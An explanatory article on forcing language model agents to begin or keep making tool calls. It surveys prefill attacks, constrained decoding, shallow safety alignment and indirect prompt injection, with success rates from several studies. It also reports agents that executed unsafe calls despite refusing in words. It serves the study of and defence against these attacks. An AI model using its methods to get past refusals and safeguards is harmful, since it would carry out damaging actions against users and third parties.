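# Forced and repeated tool calls as attacks on language model agents

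## What are tool calls, refusals and prefills?

A language model agent is a language model connected to software that can take actions such as searching the web, reading a mailbox, running a program or issuing a refund. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured output that names a function and its arguments, which the software then executes. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal normally comes at the start of a reply, before the agent has taken any action. Attacks with forced and repeated tool calls make the reply open with a call, keep the model making calls, or give it a history in which the harmful work is already under way, so that the refusal comes late or not at all.

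### One token at a time

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text in front of it. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the probability of the next token as $P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the request and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the reply so far. Multiplying these terms together gives the probability of a whole reply of $T$ tokens:

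$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model does not revise a token after writing it. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, and the same tokens give the same probabilities whoever wrote them, so if someone else supplies the first ten tokens of a reply, the model continues as if it had written them itself.

### How a conversation becomes a sequence

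A language model receives a chat as one long string of tokens, although the user sees separate messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of open models, explains that a chat template joins the messages and inserts control tokens to mark where each one starts and stops and which role it belongs to. The usual roles are system (standing instructions), user, and assistant (the model). Agents add a tool role for the results of tool calls. The control tokens differ between models, even those fine-tuned from the same base, and a model performs much worse with the wrong ones.

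Just before the model's turn, most templates add the marker that opens an assistant message. If a programmer leaves this marker out, the model may continue writing the user's message. A few tokens therefore determine whose turn it is, and whoever controls the template can set them.

Tool definitions are part of the same stream as the rest of the model's input. A developer sends a list of functions, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's servers insert these into the system message in a syntax the model was trained on, and developers pay for them as input tokens. Anthropic likewise builds a system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and any instructions the developer wrote.

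A tool call is also made of tokens. This is easiest to see in gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, because OpenAI (2025) published the raw format. Every message has a header that names its recipient. An ordinary answer is addressed to the user. The header of a tool call names a function instead, and is followed by the arguments and a special stop token that hands control to the software. A few tokens near the start of the message therefore determine whether the model's output is an answer or a tool call. OpenAI's (2024) first Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, notes that either the model or a setting in the request can supply the recipient. If the setting supplies it, someone other than the model has decided that there will be a call.

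### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives a harmless example. A developer's program sends the model a question about the weather in San Francisco and the definition of one tool for looking up the weather. The model replies with a call to that tool, with the city and state as the argument. The reply also includes a flag showing that it ended in a tool call. The program runs the lookup and gets back 15 degrees Celsius and partly cloudy. It then adds the call and the result to the conversation and sends it all to the model again, and the model answers in prose.

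That is one turn of the agent loop, and longer jobs repeat it many times. In the version that Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes, the program keeps running tools as long as each reply ends in a tool call, and it stops when a reply ends any other way, such as with a final answer, a length limit or a refusal. According to the guide, "The model never runs anything on its own." Either the developer's code or the provider's servers run the tools. When the provider's servers run them, the operation has usually finished before the developer sees the reply.

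Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, describe the loop in symbols. At step $t$ the model has a context $c_t$, which holds the history so far and the tool specifications. The model and the software around it use this context to produce an action $a_t$. Executing the action returns an observation $o_{t+1}$ and may change the state of the outside world from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. The action and the observation then go into the next context, $c_{t+1}$. The full record of a run is called its trajectory.

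The notation separates the context from the state $s$, which are easy to confuse in a chat transcript. The context is text that a developer can edit, shorten or delete. The state is a mailbox, a database or a bank account.

### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is when a model declines a request on the grounds that it is harmful. Researchers who count refusals in agents need to separate them from failures that have other causes, which are common. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal only if the model explicitly declines because the action is harmful, unsafe or disallowed. It does not count a reply that merely reports a missing tool, which seems right because the same model might well have gone ahead if it had the tool. The automatic judge for AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, uses a similar definition. Its instructions,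 reproduced in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), exclude replies that blame technical problems and replies that voice a moral reservation but then help anyway.

*When Refusals Fail* (2025) distinguishes immediate refusals, which directly follow the task description, from delayed refusals, which follow one or more executed tool calls. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports cases in which Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, explicitly refused in words, but the log for the same turn showed that the unsafe call was still executed.

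### Prefills and forced tool calls

A prefill is text placed at the start of the model's reply, which the model must continue. In Anthropic's interface, on models that allow it, a developer ends the list of messages with an unfinished assistant message, and Anthropic specifies that the response continues immediately from there. Prefills have routine, legitimate uses. In an example from DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, a developer begins the reply with the start of a code block so that the model writes Python without conversational text.

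In a prefill attack, the attacker picks the first $k$ tokens, written $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the model takes over from token $k+1$:

$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

Unlike the product above, this one doesn't include the first $k$ factors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives some compliant opening a probability of 1 in 1,000, and that once the opening is in place it goes on to comply 9 times in 10. Without a prefill, the model complies by this route about 9 times in 10,000. With the opening prefilled, the same model complies 9 times in 10. Training had protected the model by making the opening unlikely, but that protection has no effect when the attacker supplies the opening.

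*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) distinguishes a short fixed prefill, such as an affirmative opening phrase, from a deep prefill, which runs to several sentences or contains part of the answer. It also counts the template's control tokens as part of the text that each prediction depends on.

A forced tool call is a request setting that requires the model to respond with a tool call. By default, the model may call no functions, one, or several. OpenAI lets developers require at least one call or a call to a particular function. Anthropic has offered the same two options, and implements them by prefilling the assistant message, so the model writes no ordinary prose before the call. When a call isn't forced, Claude often writes a sentence first, for instance to tell the user that it will check the weather, and a refusal would go in the same place.

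The field has no settled vocabulary. "Prompt forcing" is a convenient label for any method that sets how a model's reply begins, and "repeated-tool-call attack" for any method that makes an agent keep making calls when it should stop, but neither is a standard term. Papers mostly use the terms "prefilling", "prefill attack" and "forced tool call" or "forced function call". *The Dark Side of Function Calling* (2024), for example, describes using the providers' forced-call settings to make GPT and Claude models call a function that its researchers had written as a jailbreak (a way around safety training).

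### Who can force what

All of this depends on access, and four kinds of attacker have very different amounts of it.

People who run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have the most control over prefills. The software on their own machine builds the token sequence, so they can write any opening they like. With some reasoning models they can also prefill the private reasoning that comes before the answer, which Hugging Face documents as an ordinary feature. Outside safeguards help little because, as Struppek and colleagues point out, a local user can switch off filters on inputs and outputs. Any resistance therefore has to come from the model's own training.

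Developers who send requests to a model on its provider's servers through an API can do only what the provider permits, and providers now differ in what they permit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that both models return an error for prefills and forced tool calls, and that Claude Opus 5.5 also rejects forced calls. OpenAI still offers forced calls, according to its guide. DeepSeek's API accepts prefills in beta, and Huawei Cloud's documentation, updated in August 2026, says its model service does too.

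Developers can also control the conversation history, because their program normally sends it with each API call. OpenAI describes messages with the assistant role as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions", but a developer can invent these messages, including tool calls that the model never made.

An ordinary user of someone else's application controls only the user messages. Dai and colleagues assume such an attacker, a malicious requester who knows which tools the agent has and watches it work, but cannot alter the model, the software, the tools or the credentials. This user can ask the agent to call a tool before it writes anything else, but that request is part of $x$ in the formula. It may shift the probabilities of the reply's first tokens, but the model still has to produce those tokens, so it can still refuse. However, if the application's builder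 has switched on forced calls for reliability, the model must begin its reply to every user with a call, and a malicious user benefits from forcing without any special access.

The last kind of attacker is a third party who plants text in a web page, an email or a file and waits for the agent to fetch it, a technique that researchers call indirect prompt injection. To test agents against it, *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) inserted hostile instructions at the beginning, middle or end of a tool's response. Some were meant to make the agent leak user data through a messaging function, others to replace its task or dictate the format of its output. In its first Model Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, OpenAI told models to treat instructions in tool outputs as information, not as orders. A third party cannot prefill the model's reply, because the planted text arrives in the tool's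 message. It can still influence the next call and later ones, so this kind of attacker is better placed to prolong a run than to determine how it starts.

The victims also depend on who the attacker is. A developer or a person running an open-weight model who forces a harmful call usually does it with tools they set up themselves, and the harm falls on outsiders, such as the recipient of a fraudulent email. Ordinary users and third parties use an agent to harm the organisation that deployed it or the person it works for.

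### Why a late refusal costs more in an agent

When a chatbot writes half a paragraph of something harmful and then refuses to continue, the damage is limited to what that half paragraph contained. If the application hasn't shown the text yet, it can still withhold it. Dai and colleagues note that a system can often filter harmful text before it reaches anything downstream, while an action taken through a tool may change the outside world in ways that are hard to reverse. If the first call in a run sends an email and the model refuses in its next message, the refusal comes too late to stop the email.

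The harm from a delayed refusal depends on what the earlier tool calls did. *When Refusals Fail* suggests that some refusals are delayed because the first steps are dual-use, so a model may run a search that would be innocent in another context and refuse only the harmful act itself. Such a delay may do little damage. But in a data theft, the early steps that gather the information can already be harmful.

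Refusal rates can hide whether an agent refused before or after acting. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* describes AgentHarm scoring in which a run counts as refused if any message in it is a refusal. An agent that sends the email and then declines to continue is scored the same as one that declined at the start.

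## Why do the first tokens of a reply decide so much?

Safety training changes a language model's behaviour mostly at the very start of its replies. A reply that opens with a refusal nearly always stays a refusal, but if someone else supplies a different opening, much of the protection disappears. Qi, Panda and colleagues named this pattern shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (June 2024). "Alignment" here means the training that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an aligned model that declines harmful requests. It is shallow if it changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of the reply. Other groups had already noticed similar differences between early and late tokens, but the idea as researchers now use it comes from this paper.

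### Measuring the depth of safety training

To find where in a reply the training had made a difference, Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their base models one token at a time. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. At position $t$ of a reply it is

$$D_t = \sum_{v} P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

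where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Both models receive the same request $x$ and the same reply so far.

As an invented example, suppose only two first tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. The aligned model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.99, and the base model gives it 0.10. The divergence is then about 2.2 (using natural logarithms). If both models give the same probabilities twenty tokens later, the divergence there is zero, which means safety training has changed nothing at that position.

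The result depends on which replies are used to measure it. Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark. They then measured the divergence between aligned and base models along those answers, using one pair from the Llama 2 family and one from the Gemma family. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. So once part of a harmful answer is in place, the aligned model predicts the next words much as its base model would, which had no safety training.

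Two experiments with prefills support this. In one, Qi and colleagues gave refusal openings to base models. Aligned models tend to refuse in the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI instructions. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of them, but when the researchers started its replies with one of five short refusal phrases, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%. For the Gemma-7B base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Neither model had learned to refuse, but both had been trained on enough ordinary text to predict that the requested help rarely follows "I apologize, but I cannot". The aligned versions gave no harmful replies after any of the five phrases.

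The other experiment gave harmful openings to aligned models. Without a prefill, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced no harmful replies on the benchmark. Qi and colleagues prefilled the first tokens of the harmful answers and let the model continue, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Prefilled tokens | Harmful replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Most of the effect comes from the first five tokens. But even when the reply already began with forty tokens of a harmful answer, in 43% of cases the model did not produce a harmful continuation, so its safety training had some effect beyond the opening.

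Attackers who can't write into the reply can still influence its first tokens indirectly. One well-known method searches for a string of characters to add to the request that maximises the probability of the reply beginning with an affirmative phrase. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 36.5% of the HEx-PHI instructions. Varying the sampling settings until the reply happened to begin differently succeeded on 54.9%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and it changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens.

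### Why training settles on a shortcut

A model can make a harmful answer very unlikely by making only its first tokens unlikely, even if it learns nothing about the later ones. Standard training rarely tests what the model does after a harmful opening. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies that people wrote, and as Qi and colleagues point out, nobody naturally writes the start of a harmful answer and then refuses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model gets rewards for its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, and training almost never penalizes what it would write next.

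Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns this into a theorem. Let $h_t$ be the harm to expect from the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. If training minimises the average harm of whole replies, then the push it gives the model's parameters $\theta$ through position $t$ is

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[\operatorname{Cov}_{y_t}\left(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

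The covariance reflects whether the choice of token at position $t$ changes the expected harm. If the opening has already settled whether the reply will be harmful, later tokens make no difference, and $G_t$ is exactly zero at those positions. Young calls the last position that makes a difference the harm horizon. Beyond it, more data or longer training with the same objective would not help. The theory also predicts the shape of the KL curve, because the divergence at each position should follow how much that position affects harm.

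Real replies need not have such a clear horizon. A model that has started a harmful answer could still refuse partway through, and then its later tokens would matter. However, the formula averages over replies that the model itself writes, and an aligned model rarely starts a harmful answer, so these cases add little to the average.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by another route in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They argue that a base model already continues a refusal well once it has begun, so the later words of a training refusal are easy to predict and teach the model little. They prove that if the model gives each later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, then the squared sensitivity of its predictions to changes in its raw output scores is below $2\epsilon$. They also measured two Llama base models and found that the probability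 of the next token rose sharply after the first positions, for both refusals and harmful answers. But the theorem needs probabilities near 1, and Lyu and colleagues argue that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text. At 0.5 the bound is 1, which holds for any distribution, so the proof describes an idealised case and the measurements are better evidence. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces the problem to training signal that concentrates on early tokens, and regards it as common to all the usual training methods.

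In one experiment, Lyu and colleagues cut a refusal off at a random point, inserted a short piece of a harmful answer and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it then produced harmful replies more than 75% of the time, although the reply had begun with a proper refusal, sometimes a long one. The start of a reply matters because it usually sets the direction, but anyone who can insert text later can change that direction, so the word "shallow" doesn't fully describe the weakness.

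Training can change this pattern. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current alignment as shallow, but it presents a model trained to write an assessment and a decision before its reply. That model's divergence from the unaligned version peaks around the decision rather than at the first token. A later section covers such training remedies, including one that Qi and colleagues proposed.

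### What happens inside a prefilled model

A language model's computation at one token cannot depend on later tokens. A prefill comes after the request, so it can't change what the model computed while reading the request. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) uses this constraint to separate two explanations for why prefilled models comply. Either the model has no strong internal signal that the request is harmful, or it has the signal and complies anyway.

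Kwon tested four small open-weight chat models on harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, and began their replies with a prefilled short affirmative phrase. Kwon also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as input. The probe uses the activations at the last token of the request to give a score from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful.

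| Model | Refusals without prefill | Refusals with prefill | Average harm score where the prefilled model complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |

Harmless requests scored 0.055 on average in the smallest Qwen model, so the signal was strong. Two larger models resisted a little more, with refusals falling from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium.

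A strong prefill seems to outweigh the harm signal without removing it. When Kwon tried a weaker prefill, one model refused 41 requests and complied with 29, and the harm score predicted which requests it would refuse somewhat better than chance.

Kwon then looked for where refusal fails by adding the harm signal back into the activations at different points in the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding the signal over the first half of this stretch brought refusals back to 42%, about the same as adding it everywhere (41%). Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. The effect also depended on adding the signal to the attacker's own tokens, since refusals stayed at 3% or below when Kwon skipped the prefill and added the signal only to tokens the model had generated.

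Models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens when they compute the next one. In the most informative test, Kwon blocked attention from the first few generated tokens to the prefill, and refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 3% to 24%. Removing the same amount of attention to other tokens left refusals at about 1%. Kwon repeated the test on the base version, which has no safety training that a prefill could defeat. Blocking attention to the prefill reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, and removing attention to other tokens again had no effect. The 7-billion-parameter base model behaved the same way.

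The prefill appears to work mainly because language models continue the text in front of them, with or without safety training, and not because it switches off a safety mechanism. Safety training makes refusal modestly more likely, which shows once the prefill's influence weakens. This evidence strongly supports the account from conditional probabilities, though most of it comes from very small models. Cutting attention from those few tokens restored refusals in only about a quarter of cases, so that attention can't be the whole mechanism.

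### Classifying the request instead of the reply

Kwon concludes that a safety check should read the request, not the reply. A prefill defeats the model's own refusal because the refusal has to appear in the reply, which the attacker has already started writing. A classifier that reads only the request gives the same answer with or without the prefill. On a mix of AdvBench requests and ordinary harmless ones, Kwon's probe caught every harmful request and raised no false alarms. Kwon doesn't present this placement as new, since commercial input filters already work this way.

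The probe's perfect score does not carry over to other data. On harmful requests with different phrasing, its average score was only 0.49, and it flagged 12% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Training it on more varied harmful requests raised the false alarm rate to 64%. Attacks that disguise the request also change the text the classifier receives, so it is immune only to attacks on the reply. A separate filter could still check the finished reply, which would contain the harmful text. Struppek and colleagues used two such classifiers to score their attacks. A check on the request can run before the model has written anything, including a tool call, but in an agent, harmful instructions may arrive later, inside a tool's result.

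The signal may also be recoverable partway through a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant message into the middle of generated text. Activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless content much more clearly than activations at the last generated word.

### Defending with examples in the prompt

If prefilling works through ordinary continuation, a defender can try to make a change of course look like one. In December 2024, Xue, Liu and colleagues tried this in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* by adding example exchanges to the prompt, which requires no further training. They tested models from the Llama, Falcon, Vicuna and Mistral families with six prefilled tokens.

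Examples of plain refusals often failed to stop the attack. On AdvBench, the attack succeeded against Vicuna-7B 92.1% of the time without examples and 91.2% with them, counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success. Examples in which the reply starts to comply and then switches to refusing with a word like "however" cut the rate to 16.0%. The continuation account predicts this, because a plain refusal shows the model how to begin a reply, but the prefill has already set the beginning.

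Even with the better examples, Mistral-7B's rate fell only from 92.5% to 83.7%, and Vicuna-7B's hardly changed on SorryBench, another set of harmful requests. Combining the prefill with other jailbreaks weakened the defence. Most of the models also began to refuse many harmless requests, and larger models did so as much as small ones.

Xue and colleagues also compared Vicuna-13B with a version that had no safety training, using prefills of several lengths. The aligned model did no better, though this result comes from only one pair of models. In the same study, without a defense, prefills succeeded 90.4% of the time against Vicuna-13B and 20.0% against Llama-2-13B, so models of the same size can differ greatly in how well they resist.

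### Recent open-weight and reasoning models

Struppek and colleagues ran the largest test so far, published in February 2026. It covered 50 open-weight models and 179 clearly harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They tried 23 kinds of prefill, each in five versions. A kind counted as successful on a request if at least one version drew a reply that two automatic judges both rated as strongly helpful. Against most of the large recent models, the best single kind worked on 74% to more than 90% of requests. An attacker who tried all 23 kinds would succeed on nearly every request with nearly every model, and on 75% with Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant model in that comparison. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

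Repeating a request can also produce harmful replies without any prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests when the researchers asked each one 115 times.

A few agreeable words at the start of a reply are no longer enough to make many current models comply, and the content of the opening matters a good deal. A generic affirmative opening succeeded on an average of only 19.6% of requests across six recent models, although a similar one removed nearly all refusals from Kwon's small models. The two studies score success differently, so this comparison is rough. Openings that named the topic of the request reached 47.1%, and the best kind reached 73.7%.

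With reasoning models, an attacker can prefill either the reasoning or the answer. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight models, all the strategies together succeeded on only 25% of requests. The model usually explained in its reasoning why the request was not allowed and then refused. When the researchers skipped the reasoning and prefilled the answer, success rose to at least 99%. A prefill that imitated the model's own safety check but reached a false conclusion succeeded on 92.2% of requests.

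Skipping the reasoning made the model worse at mathematics. GPT-OSS-120B normally solves 96.2% of one set of problems, but its accuracy dropped by 10 to 54 percentage points under almost all the prefills. This hardly matters to an attacker who wants facts the model has memorised, but it could matter more in an agent that has to plan a series of tool calls.

Struppek and colleagues counted an attack as successful if harmful detail appeared in the reasoning, even if a refusal followed. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, judged only the final answer and found a smaller effect. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe model in a family trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and made other models continue from there. The share of safe answers fell by a relative 36.4% on average across four models from the same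 family. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from a different family, it fell from 95.2% to 76.7%. Reasoning from the safest model in the DeepSeek family made the other models in that family safer, and raised the weakest from 14.0% to 51.1% safe answers.

Reasoning models differ in how much their first words decide whether they refuse. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, had models restart from successive points in their reasoning, on requests where the reasoning decided the outcome. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B the first sentence often settled it. For one request, the model complied almost every time after one opening sentence and refused every time after another with nearly the same meaning, over 15 continuations each. In GPT-OSS-20B the outcome was settled gradually. OpenAI had trained that model to reason about safety policies, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues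 found no record of safety-specific training for the DeepSeek model. The GPT-OSS-20B result fits the resistance that Struppek and colleagues saw when they prefilled the reasoning of the larger GPT-OSS model.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also studied the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations that is associated with refusing. Earlier work had found that removing it from ordinary chat models reliably stops them from refusing. Removing it from the four reasoning models increased harmful compliance less reliably and typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models seems harder to separate from their other abilities.

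### From text replies to tool calls

These experiments on written replies and reasoning show that an opening the model did not choose can greatly raise the chance of a harmful reply, and that the model's general tendency to continue text accounts for much of the effect. Models generate the tokens of a tool call in the same way, but because of three differences, the percentages may not apply to tool calls.

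A forced tool call could be a weaker or a stronger attack than a harmful text prefill, and the text experiments can't settle which. It could be weaker because it often contains less information. The prefills that worked best on recent models referred to the harmful topic, while a forced call may fix only that some function comes next. That function could be an ordinary search, and the model still writes the arguments, so forcing should work about as poorly as a generic opening. It could be stronger because the model may be unable to write prose until the call is complete, whereas after a text prefill it can still write "however" as its next word.

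In an agent loop, the software opens a new assistant message after each tool result, whereas a single continuous text reply has only one opening. Each new message begins with the same kind of tokens that brought back the harm signal in *Any-Depth Alignment*. If those tokens have the same effect in an agent loop, a model might make a forced call and then give a delayed refusal at the start of its next message.

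Finally, the harm in an agent run may come well after the first call. The first call may look up an address, and only the fourth may send the threatening message. Under Young's theorem, later tokens get no training signal when the opening has already decided whether the reply is harmful. Here the opening hasn't decided that, so training that scored whole trajectories could shape the later calls, if its examples included runs that had started badly. Attacks on agents also need different scoring. Struppek and colleagues were right to count dangerous instructions in a model's reasoning as a success for the attacker even when the model ends by refusing, but no money moves if an agent reasons about a fraudulent payment and refuses before it issues the call.

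## How is a model made to begin with a tool call?

A developer forces a tool call by changing one setting in the request. The software that serves the model then ensures that the reply is a call, either by writing the start of the call and letting the model finish it, or by blocking each token that doesn't belong to a call. Either way, the model can't begin its reply with ordinary text, which is where a refusal would normally go.

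### Writing the start of the call

Anthropic uses the first method, a prefill. If the developer sets the tool choice to "any" (the model must call some tool) or "tool" (it must call a named one), Anthropic's servers start the assistant message with the beginning of a tool call, which is $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ in the prefill formula, and the model continues from there. Anthropic warns developers that Claude will then write no explanation before the call, "even if explicitly asked to do so".

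The text that a forced call leaves out could contain reasoning as well as a refusal. In 2025, Anthropic described this text as a chain of thought in which Claude worked out which tools to use and in what order. Many Claude models can now reason in a separate thinking phase before they reply, but Anthropic's API returns an error if a developer combines thinking with a forced call. A model that is forced to call a tool therefore doesn't reason or explain itself first.

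When a model is made to begin with a tool call, skipping its reasoning may matter as much as skipping its refusal. Struppek and colleagues found that text prefills worked far better on GPT-OSS-120B when they also skipped the model's reasoning. However, they tested written answers rather than tool calls, and Claude may well behave differently.

### Blocking every other token

The other method is constrained decoding, in which the software gives zero probability to any token that would break a required format. Let $p(v)$ be the model's own probability for token $v$, and let $A$ be the set of tokens that the format allows next. The software samples from these probabilities instead:

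$$p'(v) = \begin{cases} p(v)/Z & \text{if } v \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } Z = \sum_{u \in A} p(u)$$

$Z$ is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented example, a model given a harmful request would begin with a refusal 97% of the time, a tool call 2% of the time and something else 1% of the time. If the format allows only tool calls, $Z$ is 0.02 and the probability of beginning with a call becomes 0.02/0.02, which is 1. The result would be the same if the original probability of a call were one in a million. Under a mask, safety training therefore has an effect only if it changes which call the model writes, not just how likely the model is to make one.

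The mask keeps the relative probabilities of the calls. Suppose the 2% consisted of 1.5% for a web search and 0.5% for sending an email. After masking, the model searches 75% of the time and sends an email 25% of the time. If the developer names the email tool in the request, the model calls it 100% of the time.

The set $A$ changes after every token. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) illustrates this with a format that has one numeric field. An opening brace is valid at the start of the output, but not halfway through the field's name. The software turns the developer's schema into a grammar, a set of rules defining every valid output, and checks it before each new token. OpenAI added the mask because training alone was not reliable enough. A version of GPT-4o trained on complicated schemas followed them 93% of the time on OpenAI's benchmark, and the mask raised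 this to 100%.

In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) define $A$ as the set of tokens that, when added to the text so far, form the start of at least one complete valid output. They also point out that constrained decoding changes neither the prompt nor the model's parameters. The model still computes a high probability for the refusal, but the software discards it.

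Masking one token at a time can produce calls that the model would hardly ever have completed by itself. Suppose the mask allows only two openings, each with an original probability of 1%. Without the mask, the model would go on to complete a valid call 90% of the time after the first opening, but only 10% of the time after the second, because it would usually return to prose. So 90% of its unconstrained valid calls start with the first opening. The mask gives each opening 50% because it doesn't adjust for how likely each is to lead to a valid call.

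If the format allows only one opening, a mask and a prefill have the same effect at the start of the reply, since the model continues from identical text. After the opening, a prefill places no limits on the model's output, but a mask restricts every token until the call is complete, including those in the arguments.

### How vLLM, Google and OpenAI force calls

The clearest public description comes from vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the program always uses constrained decoding when a developer requires a tool call or names a function. Under the "auto" setting, the model normally writes freely, and vLLM then looks for tool calls in the text. If a developer marks a tool as "strict" under "auto", constrained decoding applies to the arguments, but the model still decides whether to make a call.

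Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* describes a mode called ANY, in which the model is "constrained to always predict a function call" that fits the schema. Developers can restrict the model to a list of functions, and listing only one has the same effect as naming it. Google doesn't explain how it enforces the constraint, though the wording suggests a mask. Another mode, VALIDATED, lets the model write either prose or a call and guarantees only that any call is well formed.

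OpenAI has offered a "required" setting since spring 2024. OpenAI's *New API feature* told developers that the model would determine which functions were relevant and call them, but it did not explain how OpenAI guarantees a call. OpenAI does say that its strict mode uses the structured-output system described above, so a mask controls the arguments. OpenAI's first Model Spec said that a request setting can supply a message's recipient, so the servers may also prefill the message header when the request names a function. That would combine both methods, but this is a guess.

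With VALIDATED mode, or with strict tools under "auto", a developer can get well-formed calls while the model remains able to refuse. Developers who force calls usually also want a guarantee that the model will make one. OpenAI's *Using tool required for customer service* (2024) recommends forcing calls in customer service, so that every reply contains a tool call and the developer decides where the conversation can leave the scripted flow.

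Those exit points matter because a final answer to the user is not a tool call either. In a forum thread, *How does `tool_choice` effect vllm?*, a user posted two logs of a question about the weather in Boston. In both, the history already contained a call to the weather tool and its result, sunny and 24°C. Without the "required" setting, the model told the user the weather, but with it, the model wrote no text and called the weather tool for Boston again.

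A program that leaves the setting on and runs until the model stops calling tools would never finish, unless it had a step limit or an exit tool. It would also keep postponing the model's refusal of a harmful task, because every message would have to be a tool call. After a single forced call, by contrast, the model can refuse in its next message.

### What the model still decides

A forced call guarantees very little about what the call will do. According to vLLM's documentation, developers get "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one". When the setting requires some call, the model still picks the tool and writes the arguments, and it may make several calls. If the setting names a function, the model writes only the arguments. OpenAI's version of that setting produces exactly one call, and Anthropic lets developers impose the same limit.

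Suppose a user asks an agent to send a threatening email, and the agent has tools for searching the web, sending email and asking the user a question. If the setting requires a tool call but doesn't specify which tool, the model can run a harmless search or use the question tool to decline. If the setting requires the email tool, the model can still leave the message empty or write a refusal in it. The software might then send the intended victim a confusing refusal, which is bad, but much less so than a threat.

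A model that is forced to call a tool can write a refusal in a free-text argument, but not in a number, a yes-or-no field or a choice from a fixed list. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their program already knows, and gives the example of a refund function that takes no arguments because the program supplies the order number. This is sensible because it prevents mistakes, but a developer who forces a call to that function also forces the refund, since the model has no arguments to fill in.

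Forcing a tool call is enough to cause harm only when the tool and its fixed arguments can cause it on their own. Otherwise, the attacker also needs the model to write harmful arguments. In ordinary text, a tool call usually carries out the request before it, so starting the call makes harmful arguments more likely, just as an agreeable text prefill makes a harmful answer more likely. The next section covers measurements of how often models go along with this on harmful agent tasks.

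### Harmful text in the arguments

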